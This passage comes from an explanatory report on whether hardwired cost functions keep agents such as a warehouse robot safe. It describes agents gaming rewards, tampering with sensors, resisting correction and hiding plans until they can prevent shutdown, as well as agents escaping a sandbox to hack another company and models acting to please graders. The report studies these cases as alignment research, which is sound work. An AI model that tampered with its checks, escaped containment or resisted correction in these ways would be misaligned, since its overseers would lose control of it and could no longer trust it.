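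where z′ is the next latent state that the world model predicts. Suppose the arm has just jerked the bag. Nothing has spilled, so ℓ is 0.6, but every available action leads to a spill with a score of −0.4. V is then −0.4. The filter has to step in before the jerk, while some action still leads to a positive V.

In tests, the filter identified unsafe situations with an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 means no missed dangers and no false alarms. It reduced safety failures by 63.6 per cent compared with a robot that had only learned to imitate demonstrations. It also worked when the bags and backgrounds had new colours. But Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfectly computed filter could assure safety only in the robot's "representation of the world".

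In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested what that representation leaves out. A simulated ball rolled through a maze with one randomly placed block. The encoder received camera images that showed the block, along with the ball's position and speed. An action counted as a hazard if the action or the braking afterwards made the ball touch a wall or the block.

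The researchers compared filters that read three different encodings. They set each filter's threshold to accept about 2 per cent of hazards. They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other.

| What the filter reads | Scene pairs it tells apart | Block hazards it accepts | Safe actions it refuses | Reachable goals the ball reaches |
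|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's latent state | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| The latent state of a world model that also learned from safety labels | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| A separate encoding learned only from safety labels | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The planner's encoder had almost entirely discarded the block. In its encoding, the two scenes in a pair were typically about 80,000 times closer together than hazard scenes from different pairs. Even so, this filter accepted only 1.8 per cent of all hazards, because it rejected many safe actions too. An engineer who looked only at that overall rate would not have found that the filter still accepted a large share of the hazards caused by the block.

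Mootz and colleagues also grouped similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell holds nine safe actions and one hazardous action, a filter that makes one decision per cell must block all ten to block the hazardous one. In the planner's latent space, 96 to 97 per cent of safe actions shared a cell with a hazardous action, compared with 44 to 46 per cent in the separate encoding. The experiment used one maze and one world model, so these figures may not hold elsewhere. It still shows that a cost can miss an obvious obstacle, even without any retraining, because the encoder did not preserve it.

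A latent safety filter can also fail because the world model predicts the wrong future. According to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), optimistic predictions in unfamiliar situations can make filters miss even failures they have learned about. One remedy is to train several predictors and treat a state as unsafe when they disagree. But Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, showed that the predictors can all make the same mistake. In their simulation, the predictors continued to agree after a car entered a slippery patch where it travelled 1.5 times as fast as in training, and the car crashed.

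Cao and Bansal's filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces a moment later, and becomes more cautious as the gap grows. They tested it on a robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, it rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best rival filter. But this check would not catch the rotated heat cost, because if engineers retrain the encoder and the predictor together, both rotate and the predictions still match the encodings.

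### Freezing the encoder, refitting the cost or reading sensors

The simplest way to preserve the cost's meaning is to stop training the encoder. Some planners already use a pretrained, frozen encoder, and the heat cost would keep measuring heat while the encoder stayed unchanged. But Maes and colleagues point out that a frozen encoder limits what the world model can represent. Suppose the warehouse starts to handle lithium batteries, and the encoder produces the same numbers for a sound battery and a dangerously swollen one. Any cost computed from those numbers must score the two batteries equally, however carefully the engineers write it.

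Engineers could freeze a separate encoder for the cost and let the planner's encoder keep learning. This fits the maze results, where the separate encoding worked best. But that filter scored one short action at a time from the current camera image, whereas LeCun's cost has to score predicted states several steps ahead. Engineers would need another predictor to forecast the cost's encoding, and it could also make mistakes.

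They could also refit the cost after each update, ideally by keeping a set of recorded scenes fixed instead of the formula. The engineers could store sensor recordings of a hot room and a cool room with the same light. After every update, they would encode both again, draw a line from the cool room to the hot one, and measure how far along it the robot's current state lies. A dim room with heat 0.5 comes out 0.4 beyond the cool room under both encoders in the example, because rotation preserves lengths and angles. *AnySafe* (2025) uses a related method, in which a safety constraint depends on similarity in latent space and a calibrated threshold determines how similar is too similar.

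This would solve the rotation problem, and the stored recordings would be as hard to tamper with as the original code. It is also safer than letting the agent's own training adjust the cost. But two recordings are not enough for a drive such as concern for people's distress. Engineers would have to retrain something like the frozen classifier of human joy that Byrnes criticises. Each new version could make different mistakes on scenes outside the recordings, and engineers would have to test it again. Mootz and colleagues' 2 per cent limit holds only if the threshold comes from at least 49 recorded hazards that were not used to train the encoder or the classifier.

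A cost could avoid the encoder by reading the sensors directly. The output of a thermometer, battery gauge or force sensor means the same thing after every model update. But Nakamura and colleagues note that a rule against spills is much harder to write than a rule against collisions, which is easy to express in terms of distance.

Sensors also measure only the present. To plan, the robot has to predict what the thermometer will read in ten seconds, so a learned component, such as LeCun's critic, must translate predicted latent states into temperatures. Suppose the encoder's latent space rotates and the critic, not yet retrained, predicts 25 degrees for a room where the thermometer then reads 45. That error trains the critic to extract temperature from the new representation. The robot might behave badly in the meantime, but the fixed term would still be correct and would provide the right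 training signal. For drives with a good sensor, this is probably the best solution, and it resembles the way a mouse's body checks its thirst.

For everything else, engineers could require the world model to output a short list of named quantities, such as the distance to the nearest person or the chance that someone is hurt, and compute the cost from those alone. People could then inspect the cost's inputs. This approach fits Leventov's broader view, in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, that people and AI systems should continually bring their models of the world into agreement. He expects good interpretability tools to give people a clear view of an AI's internal states, and suggests that brain data might let an AI tell more directly whether someone is unhappy.

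The interface would still be a learned component, and some of its outputs would be much easier to check than others. Engineers can check a reported distance with a tape measure after every update, but they have no such instrument for distress. The list of named quantities would also have to grow as the world changed, because the cost depends only on what is listed. A swollen battery, for example, could not affect it until someone added battery condition.

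### When a new model has no place for the old concept

Unlike a rotation, which only rearranges the old variables, a better world model may replace a concept with several others. The designers' original instruction may then have no clear meaning. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), where an ontology is the set of things and states that an agent's model contains. If designers define a goal in one ontology and the agent adopts another, the agent may no longer be able to use the goal to judge which outcomes are better.

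Suppose the robot's new model replaces heat with air temperature and radiant heat, because it has learned that a glowing heater can damage the robot's casing even in cold air. In the old recordings, every hot room had both hot air and radiant heat, so the engineers' examples do not settle how the cost should score cold air beside a heater. In this case the engineers can work out the answer, because they know they wanted to protect the robot's electronics.

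The engineers would have more trouble with distress. A better model of people might distinguish fear, pain, effort and grief. A worker straining to lift a crate shows some of the old signs of distress but may be happy, while someone in shock may show none. The engineers would have to decide which of the new concepts matter and how much, because the old cost wouldn't specify either.

De Blanc proposed translating the old model's states into the new model's by looking for the mapping under which the two models behave most alike. This is sensible when the concepts behave differently. It would not have preserved the meaning of the heat cost, because heat and light in that example change at the same rate and so can't be told apart by their behaviour. The method also assumes that the new model contains something close enough to the old concept to be worth matching.

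Changes of this kind vary in severity. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* quotes Wei Dai, who argued in 2012 that losing faith in God is a fairly mild case, because the believer's other concepts, such as the self and other people, remain. He thought that describing the world in terms of microscopic particles was a much greater change. A warehouse robot might never need to describe the world that way, but an agent that did scientific research might.

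In the same notes, Byrnes describes a "visceral reaction updating dilemma" for a system that labels situations as good or bad, or answers as honest or dishonest, and uses these labels to train an agent's gut reactions. If the training continues forever, new technology will eventually create situations where the labels no longer match what the designers intended, and the agent will learn the mistake. If the training stops, the agent's concepts will keep changing until the earlier updates "stop 'meaning' what they used to mean".

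In LeCun's design, the fixed cost can read either a sensor, such as a thermometer, or the latent state. If it reads a thermometer, a critic can keep learning from it, but the thermometer may be a poor guide in some new situation. If it reads the latent state, the cost never updates, and its meaning depends on how the encoder changes. For heat, the thermometer is clearly better because it will rarely mislead the robot. The choice is harder for distress, because the signs that produce the labels can fail as soon as workers start wearing respirators.

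Byrnes finds both sides of the dilemma intuitively unacceptable, but he leans towards continuing the updates, mainly because people already live this way. He hopes that an agent with foresight would deliberately protect the values it cared about as it learned. He sees a similar conflict over values themselves. Locking in the belief that torture is bad rules out some moral growth and may make the agent brittle, but if designers don't lock it in, they can't predict what the agent will want later.

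Byrnes prefers a plan in which the agent advises people before anyone uses it to transform the world. That plan would postpone some of these changes but not all of them, because he thinks that careful reasoning about philosophy could severely change an agent's concepts even if nothing around it changed. Keeping a very capable robot in the same warehouse would therefore not guarantee that it kept using the concepts its engineers had in mind.

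## Will the agent change what the cost reads instead of changing the world?

Retraining can accidentally change what a cost measures. An agent that plans might also change it on purpose to lower its total cost. The warehouse robot could reduce its distress term by keeping away from frightened workers, or by taping over the camera that detects them.

Taping over the camera is tampering, which means changing the reward or cost function, or the signals it reads, instead of changing the world as intended. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates tampering with the function from tampering with its input. Tampering with the function means altering the code that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains that code. In some versions of Super Mario, for example, a particular sequence of moves lets the player run arbitrary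 code, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. Tampering with the input means altering the information that reaches the code. A self-driving car would do this if it exploited a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, then stopped driving.

Ordinary reward hacking doesn't require the agent to tamper with what its cost reads. A robot that approaches people from behind exploits a gap in its cost, but its camera still works as the engineers intended.

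### Why a planner has no reason to rewrite its cost

LeCun's planner uses its current cost function to score predicted states. Suppose the robot could load new code that makes IC₃, the distress term, return zero, and then drive past the worker in the aisle. The world model still predicts that the worker will be frightened, and the current IC₃ still includes a cost for that fear. The plan therefore costs 29, the same as without the new code, plus the effort of loading it. The detour costs 23, so the robot takes it. An agent that instead scored the plan by predicting its future code's output would expect no distress cost and a total of about 14.

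Everitt and colleagues trace this way of planning to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for programs that can rewrite any part of themselves. If θ[t] stands for the settings of the reward function at time t, an agent planning at time k adds up

R(s[t]; θ[k]) instead of R(s[t]; θ[t])

for every future state s[t]. It judges the whole future by the function it has at time k, so a later change to the function cannot raise its score. This protection comes from the way the agent plans, and it would hold even if the code were easy to edit.

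The protection requires the agent's cost function to affect the world only through the agent's own actions. Suppose a second robot reads other robots' code and gives way only to those with a high collision cost. The warehouse robot could then reach the dock sooner by raising its own collision cost, so the edit would score better under its present cost function.

An agent that evaluates future outcomes with its current reward function may also resist having that function corrected. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld in which the agent is meant to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the values of rocks and diamonds itself by stepping on two special tiles.

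| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both valuable, then collects both |
| Uses its present function and anticipates that a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and plans as if that function would choose all its later actions | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |

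LeCun's actor resembles the agent in the bottom row, because it optimises a whole sequence of actions as if it were going to carry them all out. His critic may behave differently, because it learns from the intrinsic cost that the agent later recorded. Suppose engineers update IC₃ every month in the maintenance bay so that it detects more kinds of distress. The recorded cost rises after each visit, so the critic learns to predict a high cost for being in the bay. This gives the robot a reason to avoid the bay, even though its planner assigns no value to keeping its code unchanged. The engineers could prevent this by rescoring the stored states with the new code before training the critic.

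### Why it may still cover the camera

Judging predicted futures by the present cost does not prevent an agent from tampering with the cost's input. Whether the robot has a reason to tape over the camera depends on what the predicted state represents.

Suppose the distress term uses a separate camera that the robot does not need for steering, and taping over that camera adds 1 to a plan's cost. The table shows the total cost of three plans under two kinds of world model.

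| Plan | State stands for the worker's distress | State stands for the camera's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Drive past the worker | 29 | 29 |
| Take the detour | 23 | 23 |
| Tape over the camera, then drive past | 30 | 15 |

In the middle column, the model predicts a frightened worker in front of a covered camera, so the robot gains nothing from the tape. In the right-hand column, the model predicts an image with no face, and IC₃ falls to zero. Both models may be perfectly accurate about what they predict, and the cost function and its weights are the same in both columns.

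LeCun's preferred kind of world model may or may not keep track of the worker after the camera is taped. It is trained to predict the encoding of the next observation, which is black after the taping. But a good model must also predict what the camera will show once the tape comes off, so training encourages it to keep track of the worker. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about a gridworld in which the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its lens and later remove them. If nobody ever removes the tape, training does much less to encourage the model to remember the worker.

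Cost terms that read a sensor directly are the most vulnerable to tampering. If a heat cost reads a thermometer and the critic predicts that reading, the robot has a reason to hold an ice pack against the thermometer while its motors overheat. LeCun's suggested drive for praise has the same weakness, because the robot could play recordings of praise into its own microphone.

The robot could also learn to tamper from an accident. If dust covers the camera one afternoon, the robot's memory will contain hours of states with a blocked lens and no distress cost. Training on these states teaches the critic that a blocked lens predicts a low cost.

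Giving the distress term its own camera protects it from the configurator but means the robot loses less by tampering. A robot that steered with the same camera would blind itself by covering it. Everitt and colleagues note that this deterrent disappears when the agent and the reward function use different observations.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) covers an extreme case, in which an agent can use a "delusion box" to rewrite its observations before they reach it. With each action, the agent sends the box a program that can leave the observations alone or replace them with anything the agent chooses. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents, with unlimited computing power, would use the box.

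| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward contained in its observations | Yes, to show itself the maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeker | A fixed test of its observations, passed as early as possible | Yes, to produce observations that pass the test |
| Prediction-seeker | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, to produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
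| Knowledge-seeker | Its knowledge of the environment | Not consistently, because its own program's output hides what it wants to learn |

The goal-seeker is the agent most like a planner whose fixed cost is computed from sensor readings. Suppose it needs ten steps to reach its goal without the box, and the box could produce the same observations in two. Each step of delay halves the value of success. Success is worth 1/1,024 without the box and 1/4 with it, if the box exists. The agent expects to do better by trying the box if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 256 chance that the box exists.

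Ring and Orseau point out that Schmidhuber's design would not stop an agent from using the box. An agent that leaves the code of its cost unchanged may therefore still tamper with the cost's input.

A curiosity term may discourage the agent from taping over its camera, because a taped camera shows nothing new, but it can also draw the agent to false inputs. Metoyer cites an experiment in which a curious agent could change the channel on a television showing unpredictable images. The television drastically slowed the agent's learning.

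Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that not all of Ring and Orseau's arguments are complete proofs. He proposes computing an agent's utility from its model of the environment instead of its observations, which corresponds to the middle column in the camera example. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he accepts that this requires an accurate model. He thinks an agent with a bad model would make simpler mistakes first, such as taking a pistol for a hair dryer.

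### An agent that works out where its reward comes from

Ring and Orseau assumed that their agents had explored enough to suspect that the box existed. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for such a shortcut and then defend it against people.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to learn what produces its reward. Whenever the agent pleased people in the past, a high number appeared at a certain location in a computer's memory. The agent therefore has two possible explanations for its reward: pleasing people produces it, or the high number does. If the agent raises the number without pleasing anyone and still receives the reward, it learns that only the number matters. Similarly, a bear cub that does tricks for fish may learn, once it is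 big enough, that it can take the fish without doing the tricks.

From then on, the agent earns the most by keeping the number high forever. People might switch it off or restore the old mechanism, so it has a reason to hide its plans until it can prevent this. It would also have a reason to secure its supply of electricity and spare parts.

The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen discusses in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

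- The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
- It has no strong bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from the physical mechanism.
- It can tell the two hypotheses apart with a cheap experiment.
- If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
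- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one, including people, in any contest it is possible to win.

Cohen accepts that some agents would violate these assumptions. If an agent has only seen chessboards, the simplest explanation of its rewards is that they come from winning at chess, and it may never consider the computer that keeps score. An agent that cares only about the near future may not consider even a short experiment worthwhile.

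LeCun wants his agents to plan and learn at least as well as people, so they would eventually meet the assumptions about ability. But the warehouse robot does not have to learn what IC₃ rewards, because the engineers gave it the function. Cohen calls rewriting the reward function a "phantom" problem for agents with a world model, because an agent that already has the function does not need to model how its actions could change it. He still expects such an agent to tamper with the function's input, possibly by building other agents that feed it the best possible observations.

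His argument therefore applies to a fixed cost that reads predicted observations, but it is weaker if the cost reads a state that reliably represents people. The argument applies most directly to the trainable terms. If the robot learns a task term from a supervisor's ratings, it can attribute a good rating either to the delivery or to the number entered on the supervisor's tablet, which it may be able to reach.

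### Turner's reply

Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the idea that training an agent with reward makes it a "reward optimizer", meaning an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing its task to finishing its task without reward. In his view, reward mainly shapes the network that chooses the agent's actions, by strengthening whatever the network did before the reward arrived. A robot that has only received reward by delivering crates will have learned habits that deliver crates. Training has never strengthened taping over a camera, because the robot has never received reward by doing it.

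This is a good reason not to assume that every trained agent will tamper. However, in 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a world model. *when is reward ever the optimization target* relays the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target in many other reinforcement learning algorithms.

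LeCun's planner chooses actions to minimize its predicted cost. If the world model predicts that taping over the camera will lower the total cost, the planner can choose that action the first time it considers it. Turner's argument fits LeCun's policy module better, since that module acts without computing the cost. But the module would still copy any tampering that the planner had practised.

Cohen also disputes the argument as it applies to learners without an explicit planner. He imagines an agent that gets fifty attempts at each of a long series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, the agent has to find out what raises the score and do it deliberately. He expects an agent that has learned this strategy to try it outside games.

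### Agents that could reset their own needs

In November 2026, Metoyer tested tampering in agents of the kind Turner describes. The agents learned with PPO and got part of their reward from reducing three needs. They could get at most 0.75 in total from the needs, so tampering with them might have seemed hardly worthwhile.

Metoyer used two simulated tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has up to 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent sees only a small patch of the grid in front of it. Its needs are to see new views, pick things up and open doors, and all three grow a little at every step. Finishing the task adds a reward of up to 1.

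Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. This is input tampering in Everitt and colleagues' terms, because it changes the need levels that the reward function receives but not the function itself. Metoyer trained every agent for 2 million steps and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes near the end of training. Some DoorKey runs used normalisation, which rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience.

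| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with reset | Solved without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Altogether, agents with the reset solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

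The reward did not favour this result. An agent that never finishes the task can earn at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that on every one, an agent could reset its needs once or twice, finish the task and earn at least 1.46. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7. The best policy would therefore have tampered a little and still finished the task, but training did not find it.

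Most of the agents never learned the task. Their choices stayed close to random. In DoorKey, they picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents reached the goal at some point, usually early in training. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before their performance declined.

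Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random would use the reset about once every seven steps, which should keep its needs low and earn it most of the 0.75. The frequent rewards for relief could then outweigh the rare reward for finishing. Whatever the cause, agents did worse with needs they could reset than with no needs. With normalisation on, agents that received only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 for agents with slowly growing needs and a reset.

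Charging the agent for each reset solved the problem:

| Charge per reset | DoorKey runs solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed at a charge of 0.1. On a simplified version of the grid, the best policy gained only about 0.012 by using the reset, so that charge was more than enough to outweigh the gain. The ceiling on the reward helps because it limits the gain from tampering. But the agents with the 0.1 charge learned more slowly than agents without a reset, and 7 of the 20 still used the reset at least once per episode on average.

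The evidence comes from two small grids and one learning algorithm, with nearly the same settings throughout. The reset was always within reach, and a bug hid door openings from the reward during the first episode in each training environment. Metoyer preregistered 23 hypotheses, and the results did not support 9 of them. They did support the prediction that tampering would displace the task, for both of the tasks tested.

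None of these agents had a world model. A planner with an accurate world model should avoid the failure, because it can compare a plan that finishes the task with one that doesn't. It would probably also find the reset much sooner. Finding it sooner would do little harm in Metoyer's tasks, where the needs exist only to help the agent learn, but a single reset can defeat a guardrail. If the robot clears its distress term once, at the start of the aisle, it can drive past the frightened worker and still deliver the crate on time.

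### Defences and what they assume

A penalty like Metoyer's requires engineers to know how the agent might tamper and to be able to detect it. Metoyer knew exactly which action to penalize. The warehouse robot could tape over its camera, smear grease on it or park behind a pillar. Each would need its own detector, and the robot might tamper with that detector's input too.

Hibbard's approach, in which the cost reads the agent's beliefs about the world, does not require such a list. Everitt and colleagues show that it instead needs observations that sometimes reveal the truth, since otherwise nothing would keep the agent's beliefs accurate. The cost must also interpret those beliefs correctly, and it may stop doing so once engineers retrain the model, as happened with the robot's heat cost. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent the retraining. It would not have this motive if it planned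 as though its present model would guide all its later actions.

The cost could also depend on everything the robot has seen and done. For example, IC₃ could keep its last value until the camera sees the worker again, so that taping over the lens would no longer lower it. Engineers could also make the term high whenever the robot lacks a clear view of its path. This approach assumes that the robot's record shows some sign of the tampering. If another machine hung a photograph of an empty aisle in front of the lens, the record might show nothing unusual. The stricter rule would also slow the robot down at every corner.

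Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat instructions or ratings as evidence of what people want, as in Russell's assistance game. Such an agent has no reason to trust a rating it knows is forged, but it can mislead itself if its rule for interpreting evidence does not allow for forgery. It might also force people to answer questions to get better evidence. Another version of the agent predicts what reward function people would have chosen if it had followed a safe, fixed policy, which requires a good understanding of how people revise their instructions.

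Engineers could also seal the camera in a housing that the robot cannot reach and encrypt the signal. This may be enough for a robot with one simple arm, but Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. Cohen has proposed confining an agent with its human operator for the length of a task and designing it to maximize only the reward it receives before the task ends. The agent would then gain nothing from influence over the outside world that raised its reward only after the task. A warehouse robot shares its building with dozens of people all day, so its engineers could not confine it in this way.

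## Does a stronger optimiser find more gaps in the cost?

Even if the engineers seal the camera, fix the guardrail weights and check after every update that the distress term still measures distress, the term will have gaps, such as the case of the worker in the respirator. How much these gaps matter depends partly on how hard the robot searches. A planner that compares ten plans may never find one that exploits a gap, but a successor that compares a million is more likely to. The theorems on fixed objectives give reasons to expect trouble, but they describe ideal optimisers, and experiments with real ones have had more varied results.

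### Experiments from 2018 to 2022

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made agents more capable while leaving a flawed reward unchanged. They wrote nine flawed rewards for an Atari game and simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control. They varied the size of the agent's network, its training time, the precision of its actions and the accuracy of its observations. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one.

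In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars where a ramp joins a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks let cars merge, but agents with larger networks learned to block the ramp, which kept the motorway moving fast. For example, if 20 cars all merged, they might each travel at 20 metres per second. If four of them waited on the ramp and the other 16 travelled at 30, the average would rise to 24, but the four waiting drivers would never arrive.

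The agents switched suddenly to blocking the ramp once the network passed a certain size, and true reward fell sharply. This change was hard to predict from the behaviour of smaller agents. Engineers who test a fixed cost with this year's planner may therefore learn little about how next year's planner will behave with the same cost.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports a smoother decline. A reward model is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used one large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. They trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its ratings. They then optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

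One of their methods, best-of-n, involves no further training of the language model. It writes n answers, and the small reward model picks its favourite. With *d* as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chosen answers and ordinary ones, the large model's score followed

R = d(α − βd)

The first term is the benefit of choosing better answers, and the second is the harm from choosing answers that the small model overrates. The table shows the pattern for the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.3.

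| Answers compared | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | −0.26 |

With these values, the best number of answers to search is about 43. Searching more makes the result worse, and searching a million gives a worse result than taking the first answer.

More reassuringly, they also found that larger reward models held up better under the same amount of optimisation, and that a larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, though it gained less from optimisation. More capability therefore does not necessarily lead to more exploitation, at least when it mainly improves the model's first answer.

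The oldest of these experiments is the closest to LeCun's design, because the agent had a learned world model. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom. The agent practised entirely inside its model of the game. In early attempts, it found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in the model but not in the real game.

Adding randomness to the model's predictions, controlled by a number called temperature, made the model harder to exploit. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100.

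| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent nearly always survived to the end in its model, but in the real game it scored slightly below the 210 of an agent that acted at random. The gap was in the world model; the objective was correct, since surviving was exactly what the designers wanted.

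### Reward hacking in 2026

Modern systems still exploit flawed objectives. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented and come from the scientists themselves. In one, an agent playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to fake success. The collection mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or threaten someone, so most of the behaviour appeared while researchers were trying to do something else.

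In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that broke the usual rules of good play, and some players thought its operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation produces both discoveries like this and exploits. Trying to make a planner safe by having it reject strange plans would therefore also remove many of the good ideas.

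Anecdotes cannot show how often exploitation happens, or whether it becomes more common as systems improve, because researchers remember the surprising cases. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tests this more directly by training language models in four games with built-in loopholes. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research and proposes a general explanation. People care about many features of an outcome, but a reward compresses them into one score, so very different outcomes can receive the same score. Optimisation then favours whichever of these outcomes is easiest to produce. For example, the robot saved time by frightening the worker in the respirator, whom IC₃ scored as calm.

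The survey sorts exploits into four levels and suggests that systems move down the list as they become more capable. The warehouse examples are this report's own, added for comparison.

| What the system exploits | Example in AI models | Possible equivalent in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features of good results | Long or flattering answers | Greeting workers so that they smile as it squeezes past |
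| Shortcuts that score the same as real work | A correct answer with invented reasoning | Approaching people from behind |
| Weaknesses of the evaluator | Playing to the biases of an AI judge | Choosing lighting in which the classifier misreads fear |
| The surroundings | Rewriting the tests | Taping over the camera |

A planner could choose any plan on the list as soon as its world model predicted that the plan would lower the total cost, without going through the earlier ones first.

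Wang and colleagues also blame the repeated retraining of a reward model alongside the system it evaluates, because the two can develop the same blind spots. A hardwired cost avoids this problem because it is fixed, which supports LeCun's proposal. But its original blind spots remain until engineers find them, and a planner can keep exploiting the same one.

### LeCun's reply to the July 2026 break-in

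In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly closed test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini that he has "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents, which he considers entirely preventable. He thinks that the agents did what people had asked, but that "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI companies do not understand cybersecurity.

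According to PBS's *artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, the agents hacked another company without being told to. Both descriptions can be right, because an agent can pursue exactly the objective it was given by means that nobody requested, as the traffic agent did when it blocked the ramp. LeCun's reply is good evidence against the idea that the agents must have developed a will of their own, but it doesn't show that a fixed objective is safe, since critics such as Russell worry about machines that do exactly what their objective rewards.

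His point about containment is also partly right. Better isolation would probably have stopped this attack, and it would help with a planner too. But a sandbox is another barrier that people design in advance, and a stronger optimiser can search it for gaps. LeCun needs sandboxes to contain the agents, because he expects engineers to test agents there first and find mistakes in the guardrails.

### Models that work for the grader

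A system can exploit its reward without knowing what a reward is. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts accordingly. His example of hacking without seeking is a well-known simulated boat that got a high score through unintended actions but had no concept of reward. His example of seeking without hacking is a model that considers faking a test result, decides that the grader would notice, and does the work properly. Such a model behaves well only while it expects the grader to catch cheating.

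The two kinds of good behaviour look identical while the grader rewards what developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as invented memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. The measure of reward-seeking is

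(rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the leadership prefers them)

A positive result means the model's choice matches the grader's preference. The researchers used preferences about style because neither option is better than the other. They put the preferences into training documents because a model that is given them in its instructions may treat the task as a test. They checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader's preferences.

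They then applied it to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the trend was uncertain on some tasks. Its choices changed much less when the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, or between either of them and European law.

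The most striking result came from a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but the job then turned out to be impossible without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

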